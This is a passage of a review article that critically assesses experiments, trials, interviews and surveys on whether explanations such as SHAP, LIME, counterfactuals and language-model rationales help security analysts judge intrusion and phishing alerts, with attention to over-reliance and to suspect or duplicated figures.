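*Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the journal *Frontiers in Computer Science*, includes explanations in its simulation. It defines three conditions: a detector without explanations, the same detector with SHAP and LIME explanations that change nothing, and a detector whose alert threshold and rules change in response to the explanations. Its main reported result is a drop in false positives from 18% to 6%. The paper refers to analysts throughout, but according to a short passage in the results, these "analysts" are predefined rules rather than people.

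In rough outline, SHAP shows that the detector, a random forest trained on UNSW-NB15, relies heavily on a flow's byte count and duration. Some harmless connections also carry a lot of data, so the rules adjust the threshold to stop flagging them. A developer might well make such a change after looking at a SHAP chart, and that is a sensible way to use one. But changing the detector does not show whether an analyst would judge any single alert better.

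The study also does not show that the explanations caused the improvement. It gives no separate results for the three conditions, although the second must match the first because the detector is unchanged. It also includes no comparison with ordinary threshold tuning, which needs no explanations. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms or leaves them unchanged, and a detector that flags nothing has none. The improvement therefore has to be judged by how many attacks the detector still catches, which the paper acknowledges it did not measure before and after the change.

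The starting false-positive rate of 18% is doubtful. The paper reports an accuracy of 95.3% for the random forest on data in which 65% of the traffic is harmless. If the detector flagged 18% of that harmless traffic, its accuracy could not exceed about 88%, even if it caught every attack. The 18% may refer to a smaller group of difficult flows, but the paper calls it the total false-positive rate.

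## Controlled experiments with people judging alerts

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to give people alerts whose correct answers the researchers already know, include some wrong verdicts, and have part of the group work without explanations. Such experiments are rare in security. Chowdhury and Tanvir postponed their planned experiment because of limited resources and ethics-board constraints. Some published experiments lack a comparison without explanations, and the results of one match those of an earlier experiment on bank loans.

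### A drone experiment with figures from loan applications

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 57 people judged the same 20 alerts from a detector that uses network measurements and flight data to find attacks on drone networks. Participants had experience with AI or machine learning but did not need to know anything about operating drones. The detector was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six, and the researchers chose cases in which its stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right. One group saw only the detector's verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, partial dependence plots and a what-if tool. The rest could ask a language model about the same material.

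According to the paper, people got 62% of decisions right without explanations, 74% with the dashboard and 71% with the language model. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which people kept a correct first judgement despite wrong advice, was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language model. Average trust ratings were almost the same for the dashboard (4.20) and the language model (4.23).

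However, nearly all the figures on decisions also appear in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, the 2025 experiment on loans. For the conditions the two papers share, their tables contain the same five test statistics, the same 15 standard deviations and, in 13 of 15 cases, the same average. The other two averages, both for accuracy, are 0.74 and 0.71 in the drone paper and 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan paper. Two experiments with different people and tasks could not plausibly match this closely by chance. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan experiment or explain the match.

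The numbers also fit the size of the loan experiment much better. Both papers report a Kruskal-Wallis statistic of 38.26 for RSR. This statistic grows with the number of participants if the differences between groups stay the same. A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations gives about 38 for the 306 people in the loan experiment, but only about 10 for 57 people. The table therefore cannot count as evidence about intrusion alerts. The trust ratings do not come from the loan table, but a difference of 0.03 between two displays would still mean little.

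The loan experiment is still informative about explanations in general. Participants recruited online each judged ten applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven. Some saw only the advice, and others also had a dashboard, a chat with scripted questions, or a chat with GPT-4. (A fifth group had a variant of the scripted chat and did about as well as the others.)

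The paper doesn't report how often people accepted right and wrong advice, but these rates follow from its other figures, because every answer either accepted or rejected the advice. If *a* is the share of right advice that people accepted and *w* the share of wrong advice, then

agreement = 0.7*a* + 0.3*w*

accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *w*)

For the dashboard, agreement was 0.86 and accuracy 0.65. Adding the two equations gives *a* = 0.86, and subtracting them gives *w* = 0.85.

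| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Right final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Right advice accepted (derived) | 76% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Wrong advice accepted (derived) | 70% | 85% | 87% | 93% |

Even without explanations, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong. The dashboard made them accept more of both, and the increase was larger for wrong advice. With GPT-4, they accepted wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. Accuracy hardly changed because the AI was right more often than not. No group did as well as the AI alone. The results fit the idea that explanations mainly make a system seem competent.

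The explanations also had a narrower effect on trust than designers of explainable detectors usually assume. Ratings of how understandable and predictable the AI seemed rose significantly, but ratings of its competence and of trust in general did not. Sessions also took longer with explanations, averaging 22 minutes with advice only, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with GPT-4.

If explanations had the same effect on intrusion alerts, they would do harm on most networks. In the earlier example of a day with 99 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, the dashboard's effect would lead operators to accept about ten more real alerts and 150 more false ones. This only illustrates how much the share of false alerts matters, because the participants were people online judging loan applicants rather than analysts judging network flows.

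The two changed accuracy figures would reverse this conclusion. In the same calculation with the drone paper's numbers, the dashboard raises acceptance of right verdicts from 76% to 93% and leaves acceptance of wrong ones at 70%, which would be an excellent result for explanations. With the language model, people would accept 93% of right verdicts and 80% of wrong ones. But these rates don't fit the RSR values in the same table. An RSR of 0.11 means that people who started with the right answer kept it against a wrong verdict only about 11% of the time. Participants could hardly have rejected 20% of all wrong verdicts unless many of them had dropped a wrong answer that the IDS agreed with.

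### Professional analysts with an AI agent

The strongest evidence from security comes from a randomised trial with professionals. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial in which 167 security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent that the trial evaluated. The analysts read emails instead of network records, but the task was much like alert triage because they worked through a queue of mostly harmless reports and decided quickly about each.

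Every analyst got 25 emails, five of them malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each queue. One malicious email was labeled "harmless", and one harmless email was labeled "malicious". Bono gave each false verdict a plausible rationale that did not obviously conflict with the email. For example, a fake message claiming to be from Microsoft 365 got the rationale that the agent had written for a genuine one.

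Fifty-six analysts saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with its rationale. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct. A control group of 52 worked through the emails in random order without AI. The other 59 got the emails in the agent's order, with the suspicious ones first, but did not know an agent was involved. Bono paid everyone partly by results, awarding four points for recognising a malicious email and one for a harmless one.

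| The email was | The agent's verdict | Analysts with the agent who judged it the same way | Control analysts who judged it that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 46% | 17% |

The agent's "harmless" verdicts had a large effect on what analysts decided, while its "malicious" verdicts had little visible effect. A "harmless" verdict raised agreement by 21 percentage points when it was right and by 29 when it was wrong, so analysts with the agent missed the planted attack almost three times as often as the control group.

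Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny, but the trial is weak evidence for this because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. The six-point difference between the groups has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to +25 points, so a substantial increase in accepted false alarms is still possible.

The agent nevertheless made the analysts better overall. The rates in the table imply that, in a queue of 25 emails, an analyst with the agent would find 4.1 of the five malicious emails and raise 3.2 false alarms. An analyst without it would also find 4.1 but raise 7.1 false alarms. The agent alone would find four and raise one false alarm. In this mix of emails, having analysts check the agent's work barely improved detection and tripled the number of false alarms.

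Bono draws a similar conclusion and recommends that the agent close the emails it considers harmless, so that analysts see only the rest. This way, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the agent made no mistakes and about 12% of the emails were malicious. They found about three times as many if 20% were malicious and the agent made mistakes as often as in the trial, and 2.0 to 2.6 times as many if 30% were malicious. Most of the gain came from the shorter queue, and only 13% to 22% from the analysts' knowledge of the agent and its verdicts and rationales. However, the agent would have closed all of the planted attacks, while control analysts caught 83% of them.

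The trial does not show how much the rationales contributed, because the same analysts were given both verdicts and rationales. The rationales were also in a separate file that some analysts may never have opened. The order of the emails may also have affected the results. The planted attack could come anywhere for the control group, but for analysts with the agent it always came after the first five emails, among 19 harmless ones, when they may have stopped expecting attacks.

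Bono's planted rationales were probably harder to recognize as wrong than many real mistakes, because Bono had removed obvious conflicts with the email. An agent that misjudges an email on its own may write a rationale that the email plainly contradicts. The planted rationales still seem the fairer test for feature attributions, because a SHAP chart for a missed attack would only list measurements that look normal.

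### Comparing kinds of explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to keep the verdict the same and vary only the explanation. Poinkar and Kazi (2026) did this in *An Explainable AI-Based Alert Triage Framework for Security Operations Centres* with 24 professional analysts from finance, healthcare and government. Each analyst judged 30 alerts with only a label, 30 with a label and a SHAP chart, and 30 with a label, a SHAP chart and a counterfactual. Each set was split equally among real, false and borderline alerts.

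The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome (1 for an attack, 0 for a false alarm). Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a 90% chance of an attack scores 0.01 if the attack is real and 0.81 if it is a false alarm. The Brier score is a better measure than a trust questionnaire because it penalises confidence in wrong judgements.

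Poinkar and Kazi report significant improvements in accuracy, confidence and calibration, and a fall in average triage time from 47 to 8.2 seconds per alert. Such a large fall is surprising, because a label with a chart and a counterfactual takes longer to read than a label alone. The explanations may have answered questions that analysts would otherwise have had to research, or analysts may simply have accepted the verdict. Distinguishing these possibilities would require the analysts' acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts, not just overall accuracy and time.

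The results also call for caution because the description of the study does not mention varying the order of the displays, so analysts may have become faster through practice. A third of the test alerts were borderline, with no obvious right answer. The paper's introduction also describes a comparison of log-monitoring products, although the paper is about a triage system. Given these problems, a careful replication would be more useful than the original experiment.

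*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. They classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, as a real threat, a harmless anomaly or a false positive.

| Display | Right decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Changed their first decision |
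|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Short written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

Accuracy and trust rose together, but every participant had some kind of explanation or confidence display, so the results cannot show that any of the four is better than a verdict alone. Rajhans calls the trust score "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire in which a higher score only means more trust, so someone who completely trusted a bad system would have scored 100.

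The share of changed decisions has a similar problem. It counts every change of mind after reading an explanation, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one, although Rajhans describes the changes with the combined display as justified. The paper doesn't report how often the AI was wrong, so readers can't calculate acceptance rates as in the loan experiment.

The combined display's strong result is also surprising, because it consisted of a confidence bar and a written rationale yet beat each of these alone by at least 11 percentage points. People may have benefited from opening the rationale only when they needed it. But with only four alerts per display, the choice of alerts could easily matter as much. Rajhans varied the order of the displays, but if each display always came with the same four alerts, some displays may have had easier ones.

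The results on time and effort are more believable because they match how the displays work. Participants found the counterfactual display the most demanding; it let them move sliders to see what would change the recommendation. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. If that holds in a SOC, they would be riskiest for tier 1 analysts, who also have the most reason to want a quick explanation. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, and describes the findings as preliminary.

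### Showing fewer measurements

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tried an assistant that helps operators judge an alert without recommending a verdict. It selects the groups of measurements, such as packet counts or payload information, that seem most useful for judging that alert. The operator then sees SHAP values as evidence for and against each type of attack, together with typical values from past traffic.

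The researchers first tested the assistant, ContextBuddy, on simulated analysts, which were programs that had learned by trial and error which measurements to request. When ContextBuddy suggested extra measurements, a program changed its answer if they made its classifier more confident. The F1 score rose by 2.5% on one collection of recorded traffic and 9% on another. In about 15 cases, a program switched from a right answer to a wrong one because its classifier had become more confident.

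Singh and colleagues then tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an IDS. Each person judged four alerts with all the measurements shown and four with only those ContextBuddy selected. The underlying classifier had misclassified half of the alerts. With ContextBuddy's selection, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, or 11 more correct answers out of 52, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. In the abstract, Singh and colleagues describe the accuracy gain as 21.1%, but it is 21.1 percentage points.

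Seven of those 11 came from false alarms. None of the 13 recognised the false alarm among their four alerts when they saw all the measurements, but seven did with the selection. This is encouraging because false alarms make up most of an analyst's queue, but the result depends on very few alerts.

Both the simulated analysts and the people did better with ContextBuddy, but the simulation did not predict that people would improve when ContextBuddy removed measurements. The simulated analysts improved because it gave them more. A program can use 47 measurements without getting tired or distracted, whereas a person facing a long SHAP chart may look at the wrong bars. This is one reason to doubt conclusions about analysts that are based on simulated ones.

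Both conditions apparently showed SHAP values, so the gain probably came from the shorter list and not from having an explanation. That would support the view that explanations help when they make checking easier. Singh and colleagues also left out a recommended verdict, because earlier research had linked recommendations to over-reliance. This may have helped too, since participants could not simply agree with the system.

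By contrast, participants rated their trust in the explanations slightly higher with all the measurements (5.23) than with the selection (4.95), though the difference may be due to chance.

In the last round, participants could switch between the selection and the full list. Accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and again nobody recognised the false alarm. Singh and colleagues had expected the extra control to help. Participants said the two views felt like two versions of the assistant, and they were unsure what to do when the versions disagreed. But every participant did this round after an hour or more of work, so tiredness may explain part of the drop. Experienced analysts might also make better use of the full list.

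### How false alarms and early mistakes affect operators

In Bono's trial, 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct, a much higher share than in most SOCs. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how people judge alarms when false alarms are more common. They did not use explanations, so their results provide a baseline.

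Most participants were computing students. They judged "impossible travel" alarms, which an IDS raises when someone logs in from two distant cities within too short a time, such as Seattle and then Moscow less than two hours later. Some of these alarms are false because the user connected through a virtual private network, a phone or a cloud server. Participants could consult a playbook with normal travel times, a level of concern for each city and advice on judging alarms.

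One group of 25 people judged 25 real and 25 false alarms. A second group of 26 judged seven real and 43 false ones, which is closer to what analysts see. Participants were not told how reliable the IDS was or whether their answers were right. Both groups recognised most of the real alarms, with no significant difference between them. But in the first group, 80% of the alarms a typical participant escalated were real, compared with 33% in the second.

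Layman and Roden conclude that more false alarms make analysts less precise. Most of the large drop in precision would be expected even if analysts behaved the same way, because the second group had many more false alarms to escalate. Based on their averages, the first group escalated 78% of real alarms and about 28% of false ones. At those rates, about 31% of the second group's escalated alarms would have been real. The second group escalated only about 23% of false alarms, so there is no sign that they were worse at recognising them.

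Overall accuracy was also nearly the same in the two groups, at 75% and 76%, but dismissing every alarm would have scored 86% in the second group. One participant explained that people escalated doubtful alarms so that no threat would go unnoticed, which is reasonable when a missed attack is much worse than a wasted investigation.

The second group did take longer, averaging 21.4 seconds per alarm compared with 15.6 in the first, and this difference could matter more in a SOC. Layman and Roden suggest that people verify more when a system seems unreliable, or that the second group saw too few real alarms to learn what one looks like. False alarms may also take longer to judge. In any of these cases, an explanation that helped people dismiss false alarms quickly would be valuable even if it never changed a decision.

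The playbook probably helped both groups a great deal. Layman and Roden cite earlier research in which operators who could not check alarms tended to accept them all or ignore them all. They also cite an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowledge of the particular network helped people judge alerts more than general expertise did. A SHAP chart for the Moscow login would show that the short time between logins had raised the score. To dismiss the alarm, an analyst would need to know whether this employee uses a private network with a server in Moscow.

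Operators may also react to when an AI makes mistakes, as well as how many it makes. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, watched people triage a sequence of simulated alerts with an AI's recommendations. They report that some participants grew more willing to accept recommendations, and checked them less, as the session went on. Others saw a misleading recommendation early and kept overriding the AI long after it had started giving good advice.

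If this is right, most IDSs make a bad first impression. When 9% of alerts are real, the first alert an analyst sees has a 91% chance of being false, and the first five have about a 62% chance of all being false. An analyst could get used to dismissing alerts before seeing a real one.

However, Malamas and Koutras give neither the number of participants nor any statistical tests. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and the same AI behaviour. If so, everyone met the same early mistakes, and it makes no sense to compare people who met them with people who did not. Perhaps only some participants noticed the mistakes. Those people may have been more careful from the start, which would explain why they kept checking later. A proper test would randomly assign people to see mistakes early or late.

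Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged, even if the quality of the alert was the same. Some mentioned the AI's tone as a reason for agreeing. This finding has the same weaknesses as the rest of the study, but it is plausible, and it matters to anyone who uses a language model to explain alerts. Depending on the prompt, the model could turn the same SHAP values into "this device is scanning the network" or "this traffic may be consistent with scanning".

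People may distrust an AI's advice as well as over-rely on it. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 master's students judged security recommendations from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. They disagreed more often with recommendations attributed to an AI than with those attributed to a person. Students who knew more about security were more likely to agree with the recommendations, while knowledge of machine learning made no difference. None of them saw explanations. The result suggests that operators may start out sceptical of AI, in which case an explanation that raises acceptance could at first correct a real bias. It would still have to raise acceptance more for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

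### Clouds and homes

No controlled experiment appears to have tested how people judge explained alerts from a cloud platform, or how the owners of household devices respond to alerts about them. Layman and Roden's experiment comes closest to the cloud, because its login alarms concern accounts that an intruder may have taken over. But its participants did not have to deal with short-lived machines, multiple tenants or control-plane logs, which make cloud alerts hard to judge.

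For households, the closest comparison to an intrusion alert is a warning about a suspicious email. Like an alert about a home camera, it reaches someone with no training and no colleague to ask, who has to decide quickly. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) showed 750 people an inbox with 14 emails, two of them phishing attempts. Participants thought they were testing a new email program. If they clicked on a phishing link, a warning appeared with an explanation, and they could go back or continue. Clicking the link in one harmless email triggered the same kind of warning, to simulate a false alarm.

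All participants saw an explanation. Some saw a feature-based explanation, which named a suspicious feature of the email, and others saw a counterfactual one, which described what would have made the email safe. Experts wrote some of the explanations, and language models wrote the others. With the language models' feature-based explanations, people still visited the site after 11% of warnings about real phishing and 14% of warnings about the harmless email. With counterfactual explanations, the figures were 12% and 10%. None of the differences between the two styles was statistically significant.

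People therefore obeyed the wrong warning about as often as the right ones. Cau and colleagues point out that a higher click rate is better for the harmless email, since it means users noticed the mistake. By that standard the counterfactuals did slightly worse, although Cau and colleagues credit them in the abstract with reducing false positives. The experiment also had no group without explanations. Cau and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues in which explanations reduced clicks on phishing links, but a warning can do that by making people more cautious about everything.

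Participants had little reason to question a warning because they were playing a fictional office worker and lost nothing by ignoring a harmless link. A household would face a similar choice if an app recommended blocking a smart light bulb for an hour, but it would think harder before disconnecting a security camera or the heating. Results from email warnings probably apply best to alerts where acting on a false alarm does little harm.

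The explanation for the harmless email, that the link's text did not match its destination, was also accurate, but the sender had an innocent reason for the mismatch. Similarly, a home user may read an accurate explanation that a camera has contacted a new server, when the contact can be harmless.

Cau and colleagues rejected Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the experiment, partly because they could not get them to explain why the harmless email was dangerous. The models they kept produced such explanations. This was a sensible choice for an experiment that compares explanations. In a home security app, however, a model's failure to find a reason for an alert could be a useful sign that the alert is false. A designer who selects models that can explain every alert would lose that sign.

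## What security analysts say in interviews and surveys

Researchers have asked analysts about alerts far more often than they have tested how analysts handle them. Moosmann and colleagues searched two decades of publications on SOCs, false alarms and explanations and found 55 peer-reviewed papers that included a user study. Of these, 34 relied on interviews, nine on questionnaires and seven on a practical exercise. Only 14 of the 55 made clear that all participants worked in a SOC.

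In the earlier interviews, explanations did not stand out as the main thing analysts lacked. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from theirs that a good alarm is reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. They predicted that such alarms would improve analysts' decisions but did not test this. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners. The practitioners thought explanations could help them check a model or understand an event but did not fit their daily tasks very well. Those tasks varied a lot. Seven did intrusion detection, four analysed alerts, and eight took software apart to see how it works, which can take far longer than triage.

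*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of practitioners in 17 organisations, reports that earlier interviewees made little use of machine learning. They complained that alarms were unreliable and that nobody could test the models well enough for a high-security environment. If these problems are the real obstacle, explanations that make analysts trust the same detector more will not solve them, though explanations might still help analysts identify which alarms are unreliable.

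### Ten people look at SHAP and LIME

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, showed alerts with explanations to ten people from one SOC and believed they were the first to do so. The paper is based on Eriksson's (2022) thesis, *A user-centric approach to explainable AI in a security operation center environment*, which describes the participants. They worked in Norway as analysts or in direct support of analysts, and most had a master's degree. Six had little experience with AI, and the median participant spent only 10% of their working time on alarms.

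Participants compared two alerts about a port scan, in which somebody tries many ports on a machine to see which ones respond. A written rule raised the first alert because one address had sent more than 50 connection requests in a second. A small neural network trained on recorded attacks raised the second. For the second alert, participants saw the three measurements that SHAP and LIME ranked highest, a table describing normal traffic, and a short written description.

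Most participants found the explanations useful. One said that SHAP and LIME showed values they "never would have thought of checking" and let them start with the most important ones. Everybody liked the written description, which pointed out that legitimate traffic never used the flagged protocol value.

Participants found the numbers harder to use and could not tell whether an importance of 0.18 was high or low. One suggestion for developers was to avoid abbreviations such as "swin" (the sender's TCP window size). Some participants asked for colours or graphs, and a few wanted to see all the measurements instead of three. Many also wanted to know more about how the model worked in general. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had meant to hide such details from analysts. Participants also rated the two alerts as low, medium or high on several criteria. Their ratings were similar for ease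 of interpretation and time saved, but they rated the neural network's alert as requiring somewhat more knowledge.

The display gave 8.2 as the sum of all the SHAP values, so the top measurement, at 0.18, accounted for about 2% of the total and the top three for 5%. An analyst who started with "the most important" measurements would have seen very little of what produced the score.

It is also doubtful whether these measurements (a protocol value, the sender's time to live, and the TCP window size) were worth checking. None of them is the number of connection requests, which is the defining feature of a scan and the basis of the written rule. The time to live may only identify the attacking machines, as it may have done for Subasi and colleagues, so the explanation's novelty could have come from a flaw in the training data. Participants had no way to find this out, and nobody asked them to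 decide whether an alert was real.

Eriksson built the detector, designed the displays and went through every detail of the alerts with each participant. Participants may have been polite about a student's work in front of the student, and an analyst on a night shift would have nobody to help them understand the explanations. The complaints are therefore probably more reliable than the praise.

### Context, evidence and next steps

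Before seeing the two alerts, participants discussed what makes an alert good. One called an alarm without context "kind of worthless". Participants wanted to know what an alert was meant to detect and why that mattered, which machines belonged to the organisation, and what services ran on them. They also asked for earlier analyses of the same alert.

Several of these requests would help operators calibrate their trust more directly than SHAP does. Participants wanted to see how precise a rule or model had been in the past. On the example network, where 9% of alerts are real, the message "9 of this detector's last 100 alerts were real attacks" would give the operator a sensible starting estimate of whether an alert is real, which the SHAP values for a single alert cannot provide.

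Two later publications by one team cover more people. In *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) report that most respondents had not adopted tools with explanations but were interested in them. Respondents valued confidence scores, links to known attackers, and information on which measurements contributed to an alert. They preferred charts to long text, although participants in Rajhans's experiment were quickest with a short written rationale.

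For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi and colleagues collected 248 survey responses and interviewed 24 analysts. The interviewees cared mostly about a short summary, indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as a known malicious address) and what to do next. They rarely mentioned using feature charts or uncertainty figures during live work. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They also wanted the system to connect related alerts, because a single alert often shows only one step of an attack.

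The interviews are better evidence than the surveys. *Survey Perspective* is based on 236 responses, some of them written by AI. Three graduate researchers tried to remove the AI-written responses, but *Survey Perspective* does not report how many responses were left. The survey with 248 responses appears to be a later stage of the same one, since both showed SOC staff two mock dashboards, but its description does not mention AI-written answers. *Too Much to Trust?* gives no survey percentages for its six main findings, so the large number of respondents adds little support for them.

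The survey answers and the interviews also differ on feature charts. It takes no effort to tick "feature contributions" on a list of desirable options, but analysts describing a normal shift in an interview may remember that they have two minutes for an alert.

### Different explanations for different tiers

Of the 24 interviewees, nine worked in tier 1, 11 in tier 2 and four in tier 3. Tier 1 analysts wanted brief evidence and an action to take. Tier 2 analysts wanted timelines and connections between systems, and tier 3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked and how uncertain it was. Several interviewees with at least three years of experience had little use for step-by-step instructions but thought newcomers would benefit from them.

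This may explain why Eriksson and Grov's participants asked for more information about the model while most of Rastogi's wanted less. The people in the Norwegian SOC were highly educated, spent little of their time on alarms, and in some cases developed tools, so their work was closer to tier 3. But this is a guess, because one study had only four tier 3 analysts and the other had ten people from a single SOC.

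Rastogi and colleagues propose CORTEX, a design that starts with little detail and adds more as an alert moves up the analyst tiers. A tier 1 analyst might read that a computer contacted a known malicious address, with advice to quarantine the computer and escalate the alert. If the analyst escalates it, the next person sees a timeline with earlier failed logins and related attack patterns. Feature attributions are optional and come last.

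The order suits the time each tier has, but it gives the least experienced people a recommendation with the least evidence. If the list of malicious addresses is out of date, they could not tell from the first view. CORTEX also records which panels each analyst opens and adjusts the default display to match. An analyst who habitually accepts verdicts without reading the evidence would then see even less of it.

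One published example shows the danger of an explanation that doesn't match the log. The log has three lines: a failed password for the user "admin", a successful switch by that user to full administrator rights, and an outgoing connection. The proposed explanation describes "brute-force access" followed by a gain in privileges and possible data theft. But brute force means trying many passwords, and the log shows one failed attempt and no successful login. The explanation also classifies the attack as use of the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-like system.

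This is only a mock-up, and the activity may well deserve investigation. The explanation connects events, refers to known attack techniques and is quick to read, as the interviewees asked, but an analyst would have to go back to the log to see what is wrong with it.

### Does too much detail reduce trust?

*Too Much to Trust?* reports a curve in which trust rises as explanations become more detailed, peaks and then falls. Rastogi and colleagues derived it from interviews, which they split into short statements. They scored each statement on their judgement of how much the analyst trusted the system and how complex the explanation was, then averaged the trust scores for each level of complexity. They did not show people explanations of different lengths and measure their trust. They rightly call the curve conceptual, but a reader who sees only the graph could easily mistake it for a measurement.

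The paper includes a table of 20 coded remarks from ten analysts. The averages below follow from it.

| Complexity assigned to the explanation | Remarks | Average trust score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

In the data Rastogi and colleagues published, trust only rises. They left out some data for lack of space, so the fall may be there.

The coding is also hard to follow. When one analyst called the immediate action steps critical, the coders recorded high complexity and a trust score of 9. When another called the immediate action box extremely useful, they recorded medium complexity and a score of 7. They coded a complaint about not having permission to see detailed panels as low complexity with a trust score of 5, though it is not really about trust. Because the coders inferred both values from the same remark, enthusiasm for a feature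 could have raised both.

Analysts may well lose patience with long explanations, and some said they would ignore them, but they don't necessarily trust them less. In the ContextBuddy experiment, participants did much worse when they saw all the measurements, yet their trust in the explanations did not fall. If that pattern is general, a designer who adds detail until trust peaks will add too much. Maximizing trust is also a poor goal when most of a detector's alerts are false.

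Rastogi and colleagues also report a comparison in which analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic explanations or CORTEX. Average triage time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 with CORTEX. Ratings of mental workload were 18% lower with CORTEX, and participants' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, compared with 64% with basic explanations.

The paper gives no sample size for this comparison. The figures appear in a box of suggestions for evaluating explanations, and the description of the research methods does not mention such a test. The box quotes an analyst from a "pilot study", so there may have been a small test. The box also leaves out the share of correct decisions, which matters because analysts can become faster by checking less.

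The trust figure would be hard to interpret even with a large sample, because trust that matches the model's confidence is well calibrated only if that confidence is accurate. It was not accurate for the uncorrected detectors that Chowdhury and Tanvir tested. If the IDS were 95% confident in the false alert about the thermostat, an analyst who trusted the alert to the same degree would quarantine a harmless device.

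### Settling for less accuracy

Rastogi and colleagues report that analysts were willing to accept less accurate outputs when the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The published remark closest to this finding is from an analyst who thought that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that users would learn from experience when not to rely on it.

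This view can be sensible. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to find the cause of an alert from scratch and one minute to check a suggested cause. If 60% of suggestions are right, ten alerts take ten minutes of checking and another 20 to investigate the four with wrong suggestions, for a total of 30 minutes instead of 50. If the checks are reliable, this adds no mistakes. With these times, suggestions reduce the total as long as more than one in five is right. Eriksson and Grov similarly suggest that a detector with more false alerts could sometimes be preferable if its alerts are easier to understand.

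All of this depends on the analyst taking the minute to check. An analyst who skips the check saves 50 minutes but gets four causes wrong. The false rationales in Bono's phishing trial also seemed relevant, and analysts who had access to them missed more of the planted attacks. Accepting a less accurate verdict without checking it because the explanation is good is over-reliance, even if it feels reasonable to the analyst.

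Experience also may not teach analysts when to be careful. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may not find out for weeks, if ever, and one who wrongly escalates an alert may never learn what tier 2 found. The interviews don't show which of the two readings is right, because nobody compared what the analysts said with how often they rejected wrong verdicts.

### The work of reading and defending explanations

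In *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* ("infobesity" means too much information), Singh and Mulgund (2025) conclude that explanations shift mental effort rather than remove it. An analyst may spend less time searching logs but must now interpret the explanation and decide whether to believe it. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports that the research involved 32 interviews and that people also chose decisions they could defend to auditors.

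Explanations also serve a purpose that has little to do with whether an alert is correct. Roch, Sievers and colleagues, in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (2026), note that practitioners and authorities such as the EU demand insight into AI decisions. Senior analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they wanted a record of which model had produced an explanation, when, and with what settings, which is reasonable because they write reports and answer to customers.

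The need to defend a decision could still distort it. Suppose an analyst suspects that the thermostat alert is false, but the file contains a neat explanation of why the device is dangerous. The analyst could use that explanation to excuse a mistaken quarantine, but it would be evidence of negligence if the analyst wrongly dismissed the alert. Analysts in that position might accept more wrong verdicts without trusting the IDS more, and a trust questionnaire would not detect this. The interviews suggest that it could happen, but they do not show how often.

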